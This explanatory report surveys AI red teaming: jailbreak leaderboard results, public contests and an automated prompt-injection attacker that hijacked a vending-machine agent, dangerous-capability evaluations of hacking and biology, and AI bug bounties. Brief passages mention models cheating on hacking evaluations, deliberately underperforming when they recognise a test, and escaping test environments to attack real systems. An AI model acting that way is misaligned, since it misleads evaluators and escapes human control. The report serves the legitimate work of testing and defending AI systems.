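| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
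| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of those the red-teamer built by hand. The combined total is 448 out of 1,500, or 30 per cent, but that figure mostly reflects how many hand-built attacks FAR.AI chose to include. If it had included 50 instead of 500, Grok would have been no safer, but the total would have been about 100.

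The red-teamer's hand-built attacks were far more effective than random ones, but on Grok and Gemini both kinds did best in the same domains. An attacker with little skill could therefore find the same weak points by running enough random combinations.

The dollar figures also depend on definitions. The $58 for Grok is an average over dozens of jailbreaks, some of them near-copies, whereas a criminal needs only one that works. FAR.AI made a second estimate of the cost to an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak. In four of the five domains, this was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. In biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either model, it was over $14,200 for both. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, gives $24 for hacking requests on Grok, while the second estimate is $206. All these prices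 are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking of the models stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions, so it is more dependable than any of the prices.

### What zero successes can prove

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks. Suppose that a share *p* of all attacks of this kind would work. The probability that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest value of *p* that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

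(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 1,500 attacks, *p* is about 0.002. At most about 0.2 per cent of such attacks, or one in 500, would be universal jailbreaks.

Strictly, the bound is a little weaker, at 0.3 per cent, because only 1,000 of the attacks were a random sample and one person picked the other 500. FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3 per cent would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. The test cannot rule out that many, although someone choosing combinations at random would need hundreds of attempts or more, on average, to find one.

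FAR.AI used the same reasoning to get the $14,200 minimum, taking the highest success rate consistent with finding nothing and working out what a search would cost at that rate. If it had run twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the minimum would have roughly doubled without any change in the models.

The bound does not apply to adaptive attackers. The calculation treats each attack as an independent random draw from a fixed pool. Adaptive attackers study each refusal, keep whatever partly worked and change the rest, so their chance of success can rise with every try. They can also invent methods that were never in the pool.

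FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each needs its own resource-intensive search against the live model, but it notes that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. CAISI's jump from 11 to 81 per cent came from attacks built for a particular target. FAR.AI fairly describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The zeros are good evidence that low-effort, ready-made attacks fail on these two models, but only weak evidence that a patient expert would fail too.

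### Four ways to look for attacks

FAR.AI combined random search with one expert's judgement. Developers can also use other forms of red teaming, and the main forms differ in cost, coverage and how easy they are to repeat.

| Form | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | High: days or weeks of specialists' time | Deep on the chosen harms, but limited to what the team thinks of | Low: others can rerun the attacks but not the search |
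| Open-ended exploration | Moderate: mostly people's time | Many kinds of problem, few examples of each | Lowest: each tester follows a different path |
| Public contest | Prizes, a platform and staff to run it | Many attackers and styles, but only harms that are safe to open to the public | Moderate: organisers can turn attacks into a benchmark, but the crowd changes |
| Automated attacker | High to build, low for each attack | Huge numbers of variations, with gaps where the attacker is weak | High, if testers keep the same attacker and settings |

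In open-ended exploration, testers receive the system and a broad brief, and decide what to look for. This suits an early stage, when nobody knows which failures will matter. It produces a list of problems but no meaningful success rate, because the testers do not make a fixed set of attempts. An expert team usually starts with a narrower brief, such as one domain and one type of attacker, and can test it in much more depth.

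Contests bring in far more people. Gray Swan opened its Arena, an online platform where participants compete to break AI models, in September 2024. Contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. In a month-long contest in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The prizes totaled $171,800, or about ten cents an attempt, excluding the cost of running the platform.

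A later Arena contest tested whether attackers could hijack agents through prompt injection. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one succeeded against each of the 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the reverse. Developers testing a less robust model could therefore learn much from attacks on a more robust one.

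Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan counts more than 23,000 red-teamers in its community, but it is hard to tell from that figure how many can break a current model. If nobody wins a future prize, the model may be harder to break, or the contestants may be less skilled.

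### An automated attacker: GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried to work around the shortage of people by training a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a method called self-play, in which the attacking model, also called GPT-Red, trained alongside a group of defending models in simulated settings, such as a web page or an inbox where an attacker might hide instructions. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task, so they could not earn a reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

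OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13 per cent. These figures do not show how many attempts each side needed, and a machine can make far more attempts than a person.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel a customer's order.

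OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol and reports several measures of the effect:

- On OpenAI's hardest test of "direct" prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier.
- Across all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, it failed 0.05 per cent of the time.
- Among some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, fewer than 23 per cent worked on GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90 per cent on GPT-5, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026).

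The gap between 0.05 and 23 per cent shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of attacks. OpenAI also found no loss of ability and no rise in needless refusals, either of which could have made the model look safer than it was.

The improvement is probably real, but these figures mainly measure resistance to GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol trained on those attacks, which should make it better at resisting them, and other attackers may work differently. FAR.AI's result does not show whether the improvement extends to other attackers, because FAR.AI tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections and found no universal jailbreak on the earlier GPT-5.5 either.

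GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation and at attacks that use images, according to MIT Technology Review. The weakness in conversation could matter a great deal, because Cisco (2026) found that attack success rates for single messages were a poor guide to those for longer conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the two rates differed by 55 percentage points.

People therefore still have a role in red teaming. OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person has found and asks it to find all the variations. GPT-Red's most notable discovery was a new class of prompt injection, but outside researchers came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, during a contest that OpenAI had organised.

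### Is red teaming for show?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) found that people in the field disagreed about what red teaming should cover, how to organise it and how to judge the results. A developer could therefore run almost any exercise, say it had red-teamed its model and reassure the public without reducing any risk.

In 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argued that developers had narrowed red teaming from questioning a whole plan to looking for flaws in a finished model. It proposed starting before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continuing until the developer retires the system. It also argued that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks each finding, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused new problems.

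The complaint about definitions is somewhat weaker now. FAR.AI published the number of attacks, the pass mark and the grader's error rates, so readers can see what its result means and challenge it. But this is one group's good practice, not a standard for the field, and the developers' own prompt-injection figures remain hard to compare.

The criticism of narrowness still applies to most of the work described here, including FAR.AI's, which tested models through an API with no tools and no real users. Narrow tests do have the advantage that other people can repeat them. A discussion about whether to build a product may prevent more harm than extensive jailbreak testing, but outsiders would struggle to check that it was more than a formality.

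Whether a red-teaming exercise is for show depends mainly on what the developer does afterwards. OpenAI clearly acted on its findings when it trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks. It had already used an automated attacker in this way on its web browser, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. But outsiders cannot see most fixes, so they have to take the developer's word or attack the new version themselves.

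Some researchers want the public to do more of the testing. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that a company's own team tends to look for the harms the company has already thought of, and that its members are often too alike. They describe three exercises from 2024, all of which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to run:

- In a US pilot with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and plot spoilers from a film guide.
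- At a security conference, red-teamers chosen from the pilot's 30 highest scorers attacked office software that four companies had submitted.
- In Singapore, a government agency and its partners tested models for cultural bias across nine countries and several languages.

Exercises like these can find problems that a team of engineers in California would miss, especially in other languages. They are weaker evidence against the charge that red teaming is theatre, because the companies in the conference exercise had applied to take part, and a developer with poor safeguards has little reason to apply. Several of the people who wrote the paper also work for Humane Intelligence, so they were partly judging their own events.

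Public contests are also hard to extend to the most severe harms, because an open contest to obtain instructions for a biological weapon could spread the information that the safeguards protect. For those harms, developers still depend on small groups of vetted specialists and on automated attackers that they keep private.

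## How is a dangerous capability measured?

To measure a dangerous capability, evaluators choose a harm, identify the step where a model could help someone cause it, and give the model a safe task that resembles that step. They try to get the model's best performance, compare it with what people can do, and check the result against a threshold. They usually test the model with its safeguards switched off.

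Hacking suits this method well because a computer can confirm whether a break-in worked. Biology is harder to test, since nobody can safely ask a model or a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen.

### From a harm to a threshold

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing models for dangerous capabilities. They distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, and listed nine abilities to look for, including hacking, deception and helping people acquire weapons. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or the model itself pursued harmful ends.

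In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources) and reasoning about themselves. The models showed no strong dangerous capabilities, but there were early warning signs. To learn more from failures, the researchers divided long tasks into milestones, and on some tasks a human expert picked the best of several next steps that the model proposed. The amount of help the model needed indicated how far it was from succeeding alone.

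The full method has seven steps, shown here for hacking:

| Step | What evaluators decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Who might cause what harm | Criminals with little expertise steal a company's research |
| The model's part | Which difficult step the model could make easier | Getting from one computer to control of the whole network |
| Proxy task | A safe task that needs the same skills | Taking over a simulated network |
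| Elicitation | How to bring out the model's full ability | Hacking tools, a large budget and no safeguards |
| Human baseline | How well people do on the same task | The time that skilled hackers need |
| Capability threshold | What result calls for stronger protections | Taking over a well-defended network without help |
| Margin for progress | How far below the threshold to raise the alarm | Acting once a model can take over a weakly defended network |

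A mistake early in the chain can make the score irrelevant. If criminals already move through networks easily but struggle to turn stolen data into money, a model that is good at moving through networks adds less danger than its score suggests.

The difficulty of the proxy task also determines which results are informative. If the task is easier than the real attack, a model that fails it probably can't carry out the attack, but a model that passes may still be harmless. If the task is as hard as the real attack, a pass is alarming, but a model that fails may still be able to carry out the attack with a little human help. Developers often begin with easy tests and move to harder ones when a model passes.

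Thresholds are usually described in words, so evaluators have to judge which test scores meet them. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. No single test covers all of this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, which is a weaker claim than saying that it had.

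The margin is necessary because models improve between tests. Suppose a developer wants protections in place before a model can do hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If the length of task that models can do doubles every *d* months, and the developer tests every *t* months, it should raise the alarm at:

40 ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*) hours

If the doubling time is four months and tests are run every six months, the alarm level is about 14 hours. Anthropic included a margin of this kind in its first safety policy, in 2023. It measured progress by the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It promised new tests each time this measure grew fourfold, and planned to set its warning levels low enough to allow for sixfold growth.

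### Four kinds of test

Evaluators use four main designs for the proxy task. The cheaper designs can cover many topics quickly, but inferring the risk of harm from their scores takes more steps.

| Design | What happens | What a high score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers hundreds of questions | It has the relevant knowledge | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
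| Agent task | The model uses tools on a short, self-contained problem | It can apply a particular skill | Whether it can combine many skills |
| Simulated network | The model plans and carries out a whole attack | It can link many steps without help | How it would do against real defenders |
| Uplift trial | People attempt a task with or without the model | It makes people better at the task | Whether newer models would help more |

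The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses several of these designs. Its hacking tests include 95 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag puzzles, but these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders do (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). So it began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

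The choice of design affects how large an improvement appears. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests models' hacking ability, compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on several kinds of task:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws in real products: easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same: medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same: hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same: elite | 0% | 0% |
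| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success more than quadrupled on the easy tasks but did not improve on the elite tasks, so measured progress depends on which tasks are used. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. Either there were too few tasks to tell the levels apart, or the labels poorly reflected how difficult the tasks were for that model.

Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 22 short, well-defined challenges, and the model solved 20 of them "at least once". That figure is not comparable with the percentages in the table, because a challenge solved once in ten tries counts as solved, even though the model's average success rate on it would be 10 per cent.

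### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests on models alone cannot show whether a person would do better with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet with language models and 76 to use it without them. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

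The main outcome was whether participants completed the whole workflow. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). A gap that small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.76).

The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without (*p* = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate decrease in success to a large increase. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The probability that this effect was positive ranged from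 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference to the rare novice who succeeds. Only nine people finished the workflow, and a standard calculation puts the ratio between the groups' completion rates anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

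A trial that measures performance on an easier task can produce a much larger effect. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, also a mid-2025 model, by asking participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on average, about 2.5 times the 25 per cent scored by those with only the internet. The groups had only eight to ten members each, but one would also expect the gap between the two trials if models help people write about laboratory work more than they help them do it.

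Neither trial establishes what current models can do. Recruiting novices, running a laboratory for weeks and analysing the results take many months, and developers had replaced the tested models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results. Waiting for a trial of every new model would delay each release by most of a year, so developers rely on question sets and agent tasks in the meantime.

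### Zero Energy: a hacking test in detail

AISI can test a new model's hacking ability in days. In April 2026 its main test range was The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to overcome. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

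AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the results on the hardest, Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no weaknesses planted for a model to find, and its defences are stronger.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the network with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. It has separate sections for office work, system management and research. Administrators use a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software protects individual machines from attack.

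Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, with a set of standard hacking tools but no passwords. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave it no further guidance. To prove success, the model had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, so AISI could score each run without judging how impressive it was.

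| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, both models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired software as they went. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

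Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on the Zero Energy network. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. But the runs show very little about how often the model would succeed across a hundred different companies, and another hundred runs on the same network would not help.

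Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.
- Automated software guarded the machines, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
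- A setup error in a router let the models reach internal services that they should have reached only after breaking into other machines first.

The setup error changes the meaning of the result most. AISI intended to test a whole attack from outside, but the models in effect started with a foothold inside the network, though without login details. The runs therefore show that the models can take over a well-defended network from within, but not whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

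The test's lack of defenders matters nearly as much. An attack that takes 15 hours gives a good security team time to notice it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade such a team.

Other features probably made the test harder than many real attacks. Zero Energy has none of the forgotten old systems or careless users that attackers often exploit, and Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many companies' networks. The models also worked without human help, and AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

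AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for hacking. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, since the models were given only a broad goal and had to devise their own route through a well-defended network. The evidence is weaker because the test used a single, simulated target.

The result also shows how hard it is to set a margin for progress. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but the first Astra model AISI tried solved it.

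### Why small improvements can look sudden

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, but the underlying change in skill may have been less abrupt. A long attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. If a model has the same independent probability *s* of getting through each of *n* steps, and can't go back and try again, its chance of finishing is *s*^*n*. For an attack of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, this gives:

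| Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent goes from almost never finishing the attack to usually finishing it. Models can also retry failed steps, which raises their chances further. Evaluators can anticipate this jump if they record how many steps each model completes, as AISI did on The Last Ones, instead of counting only finished attacks.

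### One try or twenty?

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also applies to hacking tasks. If a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time and each try is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

A model that succeeds at a task 25 per cent of the time will probably fail if an evaluator gives it only one try. It also has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures would still leave a lot of doubt about whether it can do the task.

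Small numbers of tries also make partial success hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten tries on The Last Ones, which suggests a success rate of 30 per cent and an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries. But the result is consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so that chance could be from about 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

The most relevant success rate depends on what happens to the attacker when an attempt fails. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on a private computer can try thousands of times and will know at once when an attack works, so evaluators should report the chance of at least one success in many tries. An intruder in a live network may get only one try because a clumsy attempt can alert the defenders, so the success rate on a single try is more relevant. In biology, a failed attempt can waste weeks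 of work and scarce materials. A novice may also be unable to tell a good protocol from a bad one, in which case twenty different answers from a model are of little use if only one is correct.

The independence assumption can also be wrong. A model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge may fail the same way every time, and 20 tries are then no more likely to succeed than one.

### What successes and failures prove

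A success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. Better methods cannot overturn that finding, but evaluators have to check how the model succeeded, because it may have found the answer online or exploited a fault in the scoring. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Evaluators therefore read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. AISI also ran Zero Energy with no internet connection, which removes one way to cheat. This is a sensible precaution now that some models have left their test environments and attacked real systems.

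A failure is much harder to interpret, because different causes produce the same score. The model may lack the ability, or the test may be broken. The evaluators may have given the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The model may also have refused the task, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write during a test, and this limit alone can decide the result. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. AISI limited one series of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so that limit would have stopped it about 3 per cent of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

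Evaluators can make a failure more informative by working harder on elicitation:

- They can use a version of the model without trained refusals, or train it further on similar tasks.
- They can raise the budget until the score stops improving.
- They can read the transcripts to see whether the model misunderstood the problem or stumbled over something trivial, such as a missing program.
- They can give it hints, as Phuong and colleagues did, to find out how much help it needs.
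- They can check that a person or another model is able to complete the task.

The Astra models solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do. Their success shows that the task has a solution, so the older model's failures were probably not due to a broken test. GPT-5.6 Sol might still have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget, but these results would be good evidence for a developer arguing that it was less dangerous than its successors.

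Even careful evaluators may have only a few days to test a model, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. After release, thousands of users can spend months looking for better ways to use it. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore needs a margin for better elicitation, in addition to the margin for future models. For the same reason, AISI treats its Zero Energy results as a minimum and believes that the models' real capabilities are probably greater.

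### When the tests run out

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only while the model still fails some of the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run into this problem with one of the best-known measures of progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on tasks mostly in software and AI research. Then they gave the tasks to models and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability that a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes people *t* hours is:

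1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. For example, a model with a horizon of ten hours and a *b* of 0.9 would complete about 22 per cent of 40-hour tasks, and would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about two hours. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do ten hours of a person's work. The ten hours refer to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works.

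To estimate the horizon, METR needs tasks that are shorter and longer than it. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, leaving too few failures to estimate the upper end of the curve. METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A developer with a threshold at 40 hours could not have told from this result whether the model had crossed it.

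METR responded with a set of longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the November results. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, even a much harder set of tasks would not stay useful for long. If METR wrote tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, a full working month, models would reach that horizon in a little over nine months. To time two people on each of 50 such tasks, METR would have to pay for 16,000 hours of specialist work, about eight years for one full-time employee. Longer tests cost more but stay useful for about the same amount of time.

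Hacking tests have the same problem, and estimates of how fast models are improving have been unstable. AISI uses a stricter horizon for hacking, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and that later models improved faster still. The first estimate implies that the horizon grows nearly threefold in a year, and the second almost sixfold, so a margin that looked safe in November would have been too small by February.

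Evaluators can avoid the cost of timing people by using tasks with no known solution, such as finding new flaws in real products. Irregular's elite challenges, which neither OpenAI model solved, still leave room to measure progress. But when nobody has solved a task, evaluators can't be sure how hard it is or what a model's failure means.

METR has also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are harder to exhaust, but people have to grade the answers and may disagree about what counts as good. A threshold that depends on such grades is easier to dispute than one that depends on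 whether a model recovered a password.

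## How does a bug bounty for an AI model work?

A developer that runs a bug bounty publishes rules on what counts as a flaw, who may look for flaws and what they have to prove. Participants send in reports, and staff try to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. Staff then pay for the reports that qualify and pass them to engineers to fix the flaws. This process works better for ordinary software than for AI models, because flaws in AI models are harder to reproduce and fix.

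### Three kinds of bounty

A security bounty pays for ordinary software flaws, such as one that lets a user read other people's data. A safety bounty pays for harmful behaviour by an AI product, for example an agent that leaks its user's private information after reading a booby-trapped web page. A jailbreak bounty pays for breaking a named safeguard. OpenAI runs one of each:

| | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty | Bio Bounty Program |
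|---|---|---|---|
| Began | April 2023 | March 2026 | July 2025, continuing since July 2026 |
| Pays for | Software flaws | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account bans | Universal jailbreaks in biology |
| Proof | A working demonstration, with a bonus for a good one | A hijack must work at least half the time | One prompt that gets answers to a whole list of questions |
| Who can take part | The public | The public | Vetted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
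| Top reward | $172,000 | $7,500 | $50,000 |

When OpenAI opened its security bounty, it asked people not to submit safety problems with its models. It explained that such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). The 2020 proposal for AI bounties had anticipated this difficulty.

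OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. By March 2026 it had paid for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the November 2026 rules, which offer up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. An exceptional flaw can earn $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. One bonus is for reports with a reliable demonstration, which helps engineers isolate the fault, and another is for returning hunters.

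The Safety Bug Bounty covers problems that are harmful but don't count as security flaws. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks and won't pay for, for example, rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and there are clear steps to fix it. That last condition reflects the objection from 2023, since OpenAI still prefers to pay for flaws it can fix. Quinn gives the top reward as $7,500, less than a twentieth of the top security reward, so a hunter who is good at finding both kinds of flaw has a strong reason to look for software flaws first.

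Google made a similar distinction when it opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It offered up to $30,000, mainly for attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak data, and it excluded jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's biology prizes

A jailbreak bounty avoids the 2023 objection by giving hunters a fixed list of questions. Anyone with the list can check whether a prompt gets all the questions answered, while there is no clear test for whether a safeguard is weak. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was the first of the series.

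| Opened | Product | Challenge | Main prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex Desktop app only | Five questions on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A set biology challenge | $50,000 |

Under OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), hunters had to apply, pass OpenAI's vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testing began three weeks after applications opened. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first hunter to get all ten answers with one prompt, starting from a clean chat and without setting off the moderation system. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts, and could pay smaller sums for partial success.

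OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. A shorter list makes an imperfect jailbreak more likely to win. Suppose a prompt gets a full answer to any one question 80 per cent of the time, and the questions are independent. Its chance of clearing the whole list in one run is:

- ten questions: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11
- five questions: 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

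The same jailbreak would be three times as likely to win, unless OpenAI also made the questions harder. The GPT-5.5 rules were also narrower because they covered only Codex Desktop. A jailbreak that worked only in the ordinary ChatGPT window would have earned nothing.

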